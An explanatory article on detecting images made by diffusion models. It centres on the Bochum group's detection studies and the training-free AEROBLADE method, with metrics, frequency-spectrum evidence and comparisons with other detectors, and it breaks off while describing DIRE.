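# Detecting images made by diffusion models: the work of Asja Fischer's group, including AEROBLADE

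## Who does this work, and what does a detector have to achieve?

Detecting generated images is a branch of image forensics. The task is to decide, from a picture alone, whether a camera recorded it or a generative model made it. A generative model is a neural network that produces new images resembling those in its training data. Researchers call this passive detection because it needs no help from whoever made the picture. Other approaches need the maker of a generator to build an invisible watermark into its output, or software to attach signed metadata about a picture's origin, though a screenshot removes the metadata.

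One group working on passive detection is the machine learning chair at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which Asja Fischer has led since 2019. Fischer previously worked in Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, according to the Lamarr Institute's *Asja Fischer* profile. The chair mainly studies the foundations of deep learning but also does security research, including defences against generated media, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Chair for Machine Learning* page. Jonas Ricker, whose doctoral work was on fake images, is first author of most of the detection papers. Simon Damm, a doctoral student, works on probabilistic generative models, and Denis Lukovnikov, a postdoctoral researcher, also studies watermarks.

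Their papers have covered new kinds of image generator as they appeared. Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022) tested detectors built for an older class of generator on images from diffusion models, which were then new, in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*; the paper appeared at a conference in 2024. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) proposed a detector that needs no training in *AEROBLADE*. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) conducted a field study of profile pictures in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*. Damm, Ricker and colleagues (2025) turned to generators that work like language models in *PRADA*, and Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) examined how detectors go wrong on compressed or resized pictures in *BIAS-ID*. Ricker's publication list at Ruhr University Bochum also includes work on attribution (naming the generator that made an image) and on attackers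 who alter images to get past detectors.

The group worries more about fakes making people doubt everything else than about any single convincing fake. The AEROBLADE paper, by Ricker and colleagues, describes the greater risk as an "erosion of trust" in legitimate sources as synthetic media multiply. Ricker made the same point in Ruhr University Bochum's *This is how artificially generated images reveal their true colours* (2023): people can now dispute any image, even one used as evidence in court. People also struggle to spot fakes by eye. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, by Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), found that participants told real from generated faces correctly 48.6% of the time in the USA, 45.9% in Germany and 49.9% in China, where guessing gives 50%. Labels are only a partial solution. In *That's another doom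 I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people judge news posts. "AI-Generated" labels reduced belief in false claims with generated images, but they also reduced belief in true claims with labelled images and increased belief in false claims with human-made ones.

A detector therefore has to do better than guessing and raise few false alarms, because every genuine photograph it flags as generated adds to the distrust that the group wants to limit.

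### How the generators make an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, a generator that turns a set of random numbers into an image and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until the generator's images look real. Ricker compares the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. The best-known GANs belong to Nvidia's StyleGAN family, which can generate faces that most people cannot tell from photographs.

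A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Its training begins at the other end, with a real image $x_0$ to which the programmer adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, random values drawn from a bell curve:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the picture fades as the noise grows. A network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise, predicts the noise component, removes a little of it, and repeats. Early versions repeated this several hundred times. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt, which steers each step.

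Running all the diffusion steps on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, avoid most of it by working on a compressed version of the image. The compression comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained beforehand.

1. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses a training image $x$ into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent representation $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$.
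2. The diffusion model learns to remove noise from such latents. It never handles pixels.
3. To generate, the model starts from random noise in the compressed space and denoises it into a new latent $\tilde z$, which fixes what the picture shows.
4. The decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns this latent into the finished image, $\tilde x = \mathcal{D}(\tilde z)$, and fills in the fine detail.

The decoder produces the pixels of every image the model generates, while the encoder isn't used when the only input is a text prompt. A photograph's pixels don't come from the decoder, but anyone with the autoencoder can still encode and decode a photograph $x$ and measure how far the copy, $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))$, is from the original. AEROBLADE relies on this distance, called the reconstruction error.

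Autoregressive image generators borrow their method from large language models. A tokenizer represents an image as a sequence of tokens, each an entry in a fixed codebook. A network, usually a transformer, learns to predict each token from the earlier ones, which gives the whole sequence the probability

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

To generate an image, the model samples one token after another according to these probabilities, and a decoder converts the finished sequence into pixels. Some newer models instead sample all the tokens of a coarse version at once, then do the same for successively finer versions. Damm and colleagues point out that GANs and diffusion models provide no comparable probability that is easy to calculate for a given image. PRADA exploits this difference between them and token-based models.

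### Trained and training-free detectors

By far the most common approach has been to train a neural network on thousands of images labeled "real" or "generated", adjusting it until its output matches the labels. The network can learn patterns that nobody has described, but those patterns may not be traces of generation. If the real training images were JPEG-compressed and the generated ones were not, then, as Ricker and colleagues explain in the BIAS-ID paper, the network may treat compression as a sign that an image is real. It will then classify compressed fakes as real and uncompressed photographs as generated, while scoring very well on test images with the same imbalance.

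A training-free detector uses a fixed formula to compute a score, such as the reconstruction error, and compares it with a threshold. It has no training set from which to learn an accident of this sort. But it assumes something about how the generator works, so it may fail on generators that work differently. Whoever sets the threshold also has to know how real pictures score.

### Measuring success

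Either kind of detector can give each image a score, with a higher score meaning more suspicious, and flag the images that score above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of generated images that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The most common summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In their 2022 study, Ricker and colleagues call the AUROC "overly optimistic" because it measures a detector's potential, while in practice the best threshold is usually unknown. They also report the detection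 rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is the share of generated images detected when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of real images. They have in mind uses such as filtering on social media, where a platform can tolerate few mistakes.

The two figures can be far apart. Suppose that 8% of real photographs score above every generated image and the other 92% score below every one. The AUROC is 0.92, which looks respectable. But a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms falls among the scores of that 8%, above every generated image, so the detector catches none of them.

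The main measure in the AEROBLADE paper is average precision. Precision is the share of flagged images that are truly generated. To compute the average, researchers gradually lower the threshold, record the precision each time the detector catches another generated image, and take the mean. A perfect detector scores 1. Unlike the other two measures, average precision depends on the mixture of real and generated images in the test. The invented detector above scores about 0.79 with equal numbers of each, but about 0.06 with a hundred real images for every generated one. Ricker and colleagues tested AEROBLADE on 1,000 real images and 1,000 from each generator. Balanced tests like this are common, but their results do not transfer directly to places where generated images are rare.

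### How rare generated pictures can be

In a field study of Twitter, Ricker and colleagues collected the profile pictures of 14,989,385 accounts in March 2023 and classified 7,723 of them, or 0.052%, as AI-generated faces. At that rate, a million profile pictures would include about 520 generated ones.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of generated pictures and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. Out of the million, it would flag about 468 generated pictures and about 9,995 of the 999,480 real ones, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be right. The table keeps the 90% detection rate and varies only the false alarm rate.

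| False-alarm rate | Generated pictures flagged | Real pictures flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 468 | 49,974 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 468 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 468 | 999 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 468 | 100 | 82% |

Catching every fake would barely raise the share of correct flags, which would still be just under 5% at a false alarm rate of 1%. That share depends almost entirely on how many real pictures the detector wrongly flags.

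The actual study did far better than this imaginary detector. Published detectors were not accurate enough, because Twitter processes every upload. The best of the three that the team tried had an AUROC of 1.0 on unprocessed faces, but 0.92 on the same kind of faces after they had been uploaded to Twitter. So the team trained its own detector on real and generated faces that it had uploaded to Twitter and downloaded again, plus 10,000 presumably genuine pictures from the most-followed accounts. A face finder first discarded 57% of the collection, mostly pictures with no face or only a small one. The researchers then took a random tenth of the collection, labelled its 1,000 highest-scoring pictures by hand, and used half of the clear cases to set a very strict threshold of about 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

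On the other half, 1.4% of the flags were wrong, and the detector missed about 3% of the generated faces. If that error rate holds for all 7,723 flags, roughly 108 of them were real pictures, out of nearly 15 million pictures in total. That is about seven false alarms per million, compared with ten thousand per million for the hypothetical detector. The estimate rests on only 455 hand-labelled pictures and leaves out 90 that the team could not classify. A concurrent study by Yang and colleagues relied on a single cue, the nearly identical placement of eyes, nose and mouth in StyleGAN2 faces. About 86% of its flags were wrong, so people had to check each one.

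Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of the flagged accounts, compared with 5% of an equally large sample of accounts with real pictures. This difference fits the team's classification, though it cannot prove where any one picture came from. More than half of the flagged accounts dated from 2023, and some belonged to networks whose operators had created hundreds of accounts in a day.

The team got its error rate this low by looking only for StyleGAN2 faces, the kind that the website thispersondoesnotexist.com provides. It chose them because, as Ricker says in Ruhr University Bochum's *How Common Are Fake Profile Pictures on Twitter?* (2024), people who want a fake profile picture often go to that site. StyleGAN2 is a GAN, so the figure of 0.052% does not cover faces from diffusion models. Ricker and colleagues describe detecting every kind of generated image, on platforms that process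 pictures heavily, as an open challenge.

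## Do detectors built for GAN images catch diffusion images?

By 2022 researchers had detectors that could recognise images from GANs they had not been trained on, but diffusion models were beginning to replace GANs. Ricker and colleagues tested these detectors on diffusion images and found that the detectors missed most of them at a false-alarm rate that a platform could tolerate. When the team retrained one detector on diffusion images, it caught nearly all diffusion images and most GAN images.

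### Ten generators, one set of bedrooms

The team compared five GANs (ProGAN, StyleGAN, ProjectedGAN, Diff-StyleGAN2 and Diff-ProjectedGAN) with five diffusion models (DDPM, IDDPM, ADM, PNDM and LDM). The two GANs with "Diff" in their names use diffusion noise during training but have a GAN architecture. Stable Diffusion is based on LDM, a latent diffusion model. The other four diffusion models work directly on pixels. All ten models were trained on the same photographs, the bedroom category of the public LSUN dataset, at 256 by 256 pixels.

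The shared dataset matters because a generator can copy quirks of its training pictures. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, found that JPEG compression had left a faint 8-by-8 grid in the LSUN bedroom photographs, and that two diffusion models trained on them reproduced it. The grid did not appear when the same two kinds of model were trained on ImageNet, a broader collection. If the GANs had been trained on bedrooms and the diffusion models on something else, a detector might have detected the compression rather than the generator. Using one dataset also means that the main results cover one narrow subject at low resolution.

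All three detectors are neural networks, named in the paper after their first authors. Wang2020 is a standard image classifier trained on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from ProGAN. Its makers blurred and compressed few of the training images for one version and many for another. Gragnaniello2021 is similar but keeps the full resolution in its first layer, and has one version trained on ProGAN and one on StyleGAN2. Mandelli2022 averages the scores of five networks, each trained on different data. The test used 10,000 real images and 10,000 from each generator.

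| Detector | AUROC, GANs | AUROC, diffusion | GAN images caught at 1% false alarms | Diffusion images caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang2020, light processing | 0.957 | 0.766 | 69.1% | 6.8% |
| Wang2020, heavy processing | 0.974 | 0.786 | 74.3% | 9.0% |
| Gragnaniello2021, ProGAN | 1.000 | 0.914 | 99.7% | 25.7% |
| Gragnaniello2021, StyleGAN2 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 98.9% | 25.1% |
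| Mandelli2022 | 0.804 | 0.614 | 29.5% | 2.0% |

The detectors' average AUROC fell from 0.947 on GAN images to 0.795 on diffusion images. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.914 on diffusion images but still missed about three quarters of them at a 1% false alarm rate. It did worst on ADM's images, catching only 5.2% of them, compared with 42.1% of LDM's.

Images from text-to-image models were even harder to detect. On three versions of Stable Diffusion and on Midjourney v5, the detector that had done best on bedrooms caught between 1.1% and 4.0% of the images at 1% false alarms, where random flagging would catch 1%. The best result for any detector was 18.3%, on one version of Stable Diffusion. Wang2020's AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.57, close to chance, and Mandelli2022 scored 0.18 on Midjourney, so it usually rated the real pictures as more suspicious than the generated ones. This comparison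 is less controlled than the one with bedrooms, because the real pictures came from a web collection and could differ from the generated ones in content. There were also only 300 Midjourney images. The newest generator in the study, Midjourney v5, dates from 2023, so these percentages don't apply directly to the generators of 2026.

Image processing widened the gap in detection performance between GAN and diffusion images. JPEG compression reduced the best detector's AUROC by about 1 point on GAN images and 15 points on diffusion images.

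### Retraining works, and carries over to GANs

To check whether the detectors failed because diffusion images contain nothing for a network to find, Ricker and colleagues trained the Wang2020 network again for each of the ten generators, using 78,000 images each time, half real and half generated. Every version recognised images from its own generator almost perfectly. The version trained only on ADM, previously the hardest generator to detect, caught more than 90% of the images from every other diffusion model at a false alarm rate of 1%.

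The team also trained one detector on all five GANs and another on all five diffusion models. At a 1% false alarm rate, the GAN-trained detector caught 26.34% of diffusion images, while the diffusion-trained detector caught 94.26% of GAN images.

Processing the images still weakened the detector after retraining. After the team fine-tuned the original Wang2020 on images from all the diffusion models, JPEG compression lowered its AUROC by only 2.4 points on average. But at a 1% false alarm rate, compression reduced the share of ADM images it caught from 99.7% to 47.1%, and added noise reduced that share to 10.8%.

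To investigate the asymmetry, the team plotted each detector's internal features on a two-dimensional map that places similar images close together. GAN and diffusion images fell in separate regions on the GAN-trained detector's map, but in the same region on the diffusion-trained detector's map. Ricker and colleagues argue that GANs leave strong traces peculiar to their family, so a network trained on GAN images can rely on those alone, whereas diffusion images have fewer traces of their own, so a network trained on them has to learn weaker traces that both families share. This explanation is a hypothesis. The team did not test it directly by removing the GAN-specific traces, retraining, and checking whether the asymmetry disappeared.

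The result qualifies a claim in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) that a detector trained on one family of generators fails on another. Ojha, Li and Lee found that Wang2020 labelled more than 99% of real web photographs correctly but recognised only 3% of LDM's images as generated. They argue that the network learns to look for GAN traces and labels any image without them as real, which makes "real" a "sink class". Ricker and colleagues reply that the claim holds only "in one direction".

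But Ojha and colleagues had found that transfer from diffusion to GAN images failed too. When they trained the same kind of network on LDM images and web photographs, its average precision on GAN images was only 0.60, where chance was 0.5. In a parallel study from Naples, *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022), Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues trained the Gragnaniello2021 network once on ProGAN images and once on LDM images. On resized and compressed images, the two versions were about equally good at detecting images from the family they hadn't been trained on.

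Later studies disagree as well. Jiang, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptPrompt*, call the transfer "asymmetric in a useful direction". They adapted CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, in four ways, using either ProGAN or Stable Diffusion images. In three of the four, however, average precision was higher for detectors trained on ProGAN and tested on diffusion models than for those trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on GANs. The clear advantage of training on Stable Diffusion was on images from the commercial tools Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, where it raised one method's average precision from 0.70 to 0.99. Liu, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *R²BD*, trained several detectors on faces from a single generator and found poor transfer in both directions.

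| Study | Measure | Trained on GANs, tested on diffusion | Trained on diffusion, tested on GANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricker and colleagues | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 26% | 94% |
| Ojha and colleagues | Average precision | 0.76 (includes one autoregressive model) | 0.60 |
| Corvi and colleagues | AUROC, mean of five generators | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Jiang and colleagues, full fine-tuning | Average precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
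| Jiang and colleagues, small added network | Average precision | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Liu and colleagues, standard classifier | Accuracy | 59–63% | 56–60% |

The studies use different measures, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Differences between the experiments could also affect the results. The Bochum team pooled five diffusion models and used bedroom photographs as the real images in both training and testing. The other studies in the table trained on one generator at a time, and Liu and colleagues also used a new collection of real faces for the test. Their GAN-trained classifier scored only 59% on other GANs, so the change from GANs to diffusion models cannot be the only cause of its poor results.

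Results for individual detectors are just as mixed. *LaRE²* (2024) reports that its detector did badly on seven diffusion-based generators when trained on a GAN's images, and better on both families when trained on diffusion images. But in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026), a diffusion-trained LaRE² reached only 50.4% accuracy on StyleGAN images, while two other diffusion-trained detectors reached about 95%. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes recent detectors that specialise in one family or the other. One that is strong on diffusion images averages 72.5% on GAN images, 17.5 points lower. Detectors trained on diffusion images can therefore work very well on GAN images, as they did with the bedrooms, but not all of them do.

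### The grid that GANs leave

One trace that could explain the asymmetry shows up in an image's frequency spectrum. The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves:

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{r,c} p(r,c)\,\exp\!\left(-2\pi i\left(\tfrac{ur}{H}+\tfrac{vc}{W}\right)\right)$$

Here $p(r,c)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$, and $H$ and $W$ are the picture's height and width. The size of $F(u,v)$ gives the strength of the wave that repeats $u$ times down the picture and $v$ times across it. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as the shading of a wall, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. In photographs, power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. A pattern that repeats every four pixels produces sharp peaks in the spectrum, even if it is too faint to see. Averaging the spectra of thousands of images makes these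 peaks stand out, because the pattern stays the same while the content varies.

In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), a Bochum team that included Frank, Eisenhofer and Fischer found grid-like patterns of this kind across several GANs. They used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. On StyleGAN faces, a simple linear classifier was 75.8% accurate using pixels and 100% accurate using frequencies.

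The team suspected that upsampling caused the artefacts. A GAN's generator starts from a short list of numbers and repeatedly enlarges its intermediate result until it has a full image. Each enlargement adds new pixels, and filling them in leaves a regular pattern. To test this, the team trained three versions of StyleGAN that filled in the new pixels differently. Copying the nearest pixel gave the strongest artefacts, and smoothing with progressively larger filters weakened them. The linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% with copying to 86.0% and then 84.2% with the larger filters. Since the three versions differed only in how they filled in pixels, this is good evidence that upsampling causes the artefacts.

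The denoising network in a diffusion model also contains upsampling steps, so Ricker and colleagues had reason to expect the same grid. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each generator. All five GANs showed clear artefacts, mostly grids, while the four pixel-space diffusion models showed almost none. LDM showed a visible grid, but a weaker one than the GANs did. Its final pixels come from an autoencoder trained against a discriminator, much like a GAN. The team suspects that this autoencoder causes the grid, but did not test this by changing the autoencoder.

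Later evidence mostly supports that suspicion. Corvi and colleagues (2023) compared three latent diffusion models. In two, the decoder enlarges the latent by a factor of 4, and the peaks lie at multiples of 1/4 of a cycle per pixel. In the third, the factor is 8, and the peaks lie at multiples of 1/8. The match for the factor of 8 is weaker evidence because JPEG compression also works in blocks of eight pixels, but JPEG would not explain a period of four pixels.

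The grid can also come from sources other than an autoencoder. In 2022, Corvi and colleagues found strong peaks in images from Latent Diffusion, Stable Diffusion and GLIDE, although GLIDE has no such autoencoder. Images from ADM and DALL-E 2 had only weak peaks. How visible the grid is also depends on the model and the method. Ojha and colleagues saw no grid in their LDM images, and the Bochum team describes Stable Diffusion's as very subtle.

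The missing grid fits the idea that diffusion images have weaker traces. Ricker and colleagues gave a simple linear classifier either pixels or frequencies. With whichever worked better, it averaged 90.9% accuracy on GANs and 63.1% on diffusion models. For ADM it never exceeded 54.7%. The retrained neural network was nearly perfect on the same generators, so diffusion images contain usable traces, but a linear classifier largely misses them.

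### Missing fine detail

The spectra of most of the GANs also had too much power at high frequencies, as did LDM's in part of that range. Towards the very highest frequencies, all five diffusion models tended to produce too little power, most noticeably DDPM, IDDPM and ADM.

To find out when detail is lost, Ricker and colleagues compared the spectra of ADM's unfinished images with those of real photographs throughout the model's 1,000 denoising steps. The spectra matched best about ten steps before the end, when the images still contained visible noise. In the last steps, the model removed too much high-frequency content. Stopping early would not help a forger, because the leftover noise is easy to detect.

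The team's explanation starts from the training objective, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted noise over all steps $t$:

$$L = \sum_t w(t)\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise $\varepsilon$, and $w(t)$ sets how much each step counts. If the aim is to give the training images a high probability, theory supplies the weights. In one standard version they are:

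$$w(t) = \frac{\beta_t}{2\,(1-\beta_t)\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$, both in training and when generating, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $1-\beta$ over all steps up to $t$. With DDPM's settings, the weight is about 0.5 at $t=1$, the final denoising step, and 0.0055 at $t=500$, so the final step counts about 90 times as much as one in the middle. Models are hard to train with these weights, so DDPM sets $w(t)=1$ for every step. This makes the pictures look better but gives far less relative weight to the last steps, which produce the fine detail.

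Two measurements fit this account. ADM's prediction errors are largest in the last steps, and IDDPM and ADM, which add a small amount of the theoretical objective back in, match real spectra better than DDPM does. But the link to the objective remains a hypothesis, because these models also differ in other ways and the team did not train one model twice with only the objective's weights changed.

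When the team used more sampling steps to generate images of bedrooms, the shortfall shrank and the images became harder for a linear classifier to detect. DDIM, a faster sampling method, reached an accurate spectrum in fewer steps.

Not all diffusion models show this shortfall. Images from ADM trained on ImageNet had too much high-frequency power. Ricker and colleagues suggest this could be because ADM's makers generated those images in 250 steps instead of 1,000, but in the bedroom test, fewer steps had made the shortfall larger. Stable Diffusion images had too much power at every frequency, though the real images used for comparison differed in content. Jiang and colleagues later found a similar broad excess at high frequencies in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The more general finding, that generated images have different spectra from real ones, has held up better. In 2023, Corvi and colleagues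 compared each generator's images with the photographs it was trained on, and nearly all the generators departed from the real spectrum somewhere in the middle or high frequencies. The main exceptions were some generators trained on face photographs that had already lost fine detail through resizing.

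## How does AEROBLADE recognise an image without training?

AEROBLADE passes an image through a latent diffusion model's autoencoder and measures how much the image changes. An image that the decoder produced hardly changes, while a photograph usually changes more.

The difference comes from compression. Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, so the decoder can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. A generated image is one of these, since $x = \mathcal{D}(z)$ for some latent $z$. If the encoder finds a latent close to $z$, the decoder returns nearly the same image. A photograph usually has no latent that decodes to exactly its pixels, so the best possible copy is the nearest image the decoder can make. Ricker and colleagues call this an intuitive explanation and support it with experiments rather than a proof.

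AEROBLADE detects whether an image came out of the decoder, not whether it was generated, so a photograph that someone has encoded and decoded once would look generated too. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, uses such copies in place of generated images to train a detector.

For an autoencoder $i$, the reconstruction error of an image $x$ is

$$\Delta_i(x) = d\big(x,\ \mathcal{D}_i(\mathcal{E}_i(x))\big)$$

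where $d$ is some measure of distance between two images. Whoever checks a picture rarely knows which model might have made it, so AEROBLADE computes the error with several autoencoders and keeps the smallest:

$$\Delta_{\min}(x) = \min_i\ \Delta_i(x)$$

AEROBLADE flags the image as generated if $\Delta_{\min}$ is below a threshold. Averaging the errors would work less well, because the large errors from the wrong autoencoders would raise the average even when the right autoencoder's error is small. The user can cover a new generator by adding its autoencoder to the list. AEROBLADE never runs the diffusion model itself, so it needs fairly little computation.

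### Measuring the distance with LPIPS

The results depend heavily on the distance $d$. When the team used the mean squared difference between pixels, average precision on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images was 0.571, where chance is 0.5. With a distance called LPIPS, it was 0.957.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, designed LPIPS to match human judgements of similarity. Pixel differences match them poorly. Blurring, for example, makes an image look very different but changes most pixel values only slightly. LPIPS instead compares the internal activations of an image-recognition network, in AEROBLADE's case one called VGG16:

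1. The network processes both images, and the program records the activations at five layers. Each position in a layer has a list of values, one for each pattern (or channel) that the layer responds to.
2. The program scales each list to length 1.
3. At each position, it subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each channel by a weight, and adds up the squares.
4. It averages the results over all positions in a layer and then adds the five layers together.

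As a formula:

$$d(x,\tilde x)=\sum_{l=1}^{5}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert\, w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat{\tilde y}^{\,l}_{hw})\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the scaled list for $x$ at row $h$ and column $w$ of layer $l$, $\hat{\tilde y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the one for the copy, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $w_l$ holds the channel weights. For VGG16 there are 1,472 channel weights, which Zhang and colleagues fitted using a dataset of 484,000 human judgements. For each judgement, a person saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the one closer to the original. So AEROBLADE contains a trained network, but nobody trained it to tell real images from generated ones.

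Ricker and colleagues also tried each layer alone, and the second worked best. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, using the smallest error from three autoencoders, average precision was 0.978 with the second layer, 0.884 with the first and 0.869 with the fifth. An activation in the second layer depends on a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, and one in the fifth on a patch of 196 by 196. In the later layers, errors fell for photographs and rose for generated images, so the two groups overlapped more. Ricker and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder fails to restore fine detail in photographs.

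The team chose the layer using the same images on which it reports its results, which can make a method look better than it is. The effect is small, because mean average precision over all generators is 0.984 with all five layers and 0.992 with the second alone. The choice of network matters more. Replacing VGG16 with the older AlexNet cut average precision on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.957 to 0.765. Zhou and Wang later saw a drop from the same change in their own implementation, as they report in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026).

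### The test on seven generators

The team collected 1,000 real images and 1,000 from each of seven latent diffusion models. The real ones came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and were ones a program had rated as attractive. They cropped the real images to 512 by 512 pixels without resizing. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1 and Kandinsky 2.1, they used software to write a prompt describing each real image, then generated a new image from that prompt so that the subjects would match. Midjourney is a closed commercial service, so they took images made by versions 4, 5 and 5.1 from its public Discord server. These were 1,024 pixels square and had no matching real images.

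AEROBLADE used three autoencoders, from Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky 2.1. The first four columns of figures below give average precision with the second LPIPS layer. The last column gives the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, using the smallest of the three autoencoders' errors.

| Images from | SD 1 autoencoder | SD 2 autoencoder | Kandinsky autoencoder | Smallest error | Detection rate |
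|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.992 | 0.716 | 0.543 | 0.979 | 98.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.991 | 0.722 | 0.552 | 0.978 | 96.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.623 | 0.994 | 99.5% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| Midjourney 4 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.999 | 99.7% |
| Midjourney 5 | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.882 | 0.997 | 99.3% |
| Midjourney 5.1 | 0.924 | 0.997 | 0.858 | 0.996 | 98.9% |

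For images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, average precision is 0.991 with the autoencoder that produced them and 0.722 with Stable Diffusion 2's. Kandinsky's autoencoder does little better than chance, at 0.552. Pandey points out that the two Stable Diffusion autoencoders share an encoder and differ only in the decoder. The trace therefore belongs to a particular decoder rather than to latent diffusion in general.

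Keeping the smallest of the three errors gives 0.978, slightly worse than using the right autoencoder alone. The result is worse because some photographs had a smaller error with one of the other two autoencoders, which moved them closer to the generated images. The generated images kept the same scores because the matching autoencoder gave the smallest error for all of them. A longer list of autoencoders covers more generators, but it also makes photographs more likely to have a small error and look generated.

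JPEG compression could have helped AEROBLADE tell real images from generated ones, but it cannot explain the score of 0.991. Web photographs are usually JPEG files, and the marks of compression remain even though the team saved the crops in a lossless format. The images from Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky had never been compressed this way. Corvi and colleagues had warned that this kind of mismatch makes detection easier, and Pandey found that JPEG photographs change more under every autoencoder. The advantage would therefore show up whichever autoencoder the team used, yet Kandinsky's barely separated Stable Diffusion 1.5 images from the photographs.

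Such differences are harder to rule out for Midjourney, because even Kandinsky's autoencoder reached 0.858 to 0.927 on its images. The larger images and unmatched subjects may partly explain those scores.

### Midjourney and attribution

Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder separated Midjourney images from photographs almost perfectly, with an average precision of at least 0.997 for all three Midjourney versions. It also gave the smallest reconstruction error for 99.5% to 99.9% of the Midjourney images. Ricker and colleagues infer that Midjourney's unpublished autoencoder is similar to Stable Diffusion 2's. Pandey found the same match on a separate collection of Midjourney 5 images, but drew no conclusion about how the model works.

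The autoencoder with the smallest error can also help identify which model made an image. With the second LPIPS layer, this autoencoder was the right one for essentially every image from Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky. However, AEROBLADE cannot tell apart images from models that share an autoencoder, such as Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5. This method also always selects an autoencoder from the list, even for a photograph or an image from a model that isn't covered.

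### Comparison with other detectors

AEROBLADE's average precision had a mean of 0.992 across the seven generators. The detector that Corvi and colleagues trained on 400,000 images, half of them from a latent diffusion model, had an average precision of 1.000 on each one. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that detector caught at least 99.9% of the images from every generator, while AEROBLADE caught 96.3% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

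The other detectors did much worse. Gragnaniello2021, trained on GAN images, had an average precision between 0.526 and 0.715. The detector by Ojha and colleagues scored between 0.682 and 0.895, but detected only 21% to 60% of the generated images at a false alarm rate of 5%. SeDID, another training-free method, compares individual denoising steps. It scored between 0.376 and 0.783, even though the team used the matching diffusion model wherever one was available.

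These results show that AEROBLADE can compete with a trained detector on unprocessed images, but not that it would work on a social network, where a 5% false-alarm rate would produce far more false flags than correct ones. A thousand photographs are also too few to measure a false-alarm rate of one in ten thousand.

### DIRE and its file formats

One trained detector did surprisingly badly. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, had also proposed using reconstruction error, but with a whole diffusion model. Their method runs the model backwards to turn an image into noise, usually in 20 steps, and then denoises it again. The absolute difference between the original and the copy is itself an image:

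$$\mathrm{DIRE}(x) = \lvert x - R(I(x)) \rvert$$

Here $I$ is the inversion into noise and $R$ is the reconstruction. A neural network then learns from these difference images to classify the originals as real or generated. Wang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 99.9% on eight diffusion-based generators, and no loss of performance after blur or JPEG compression.

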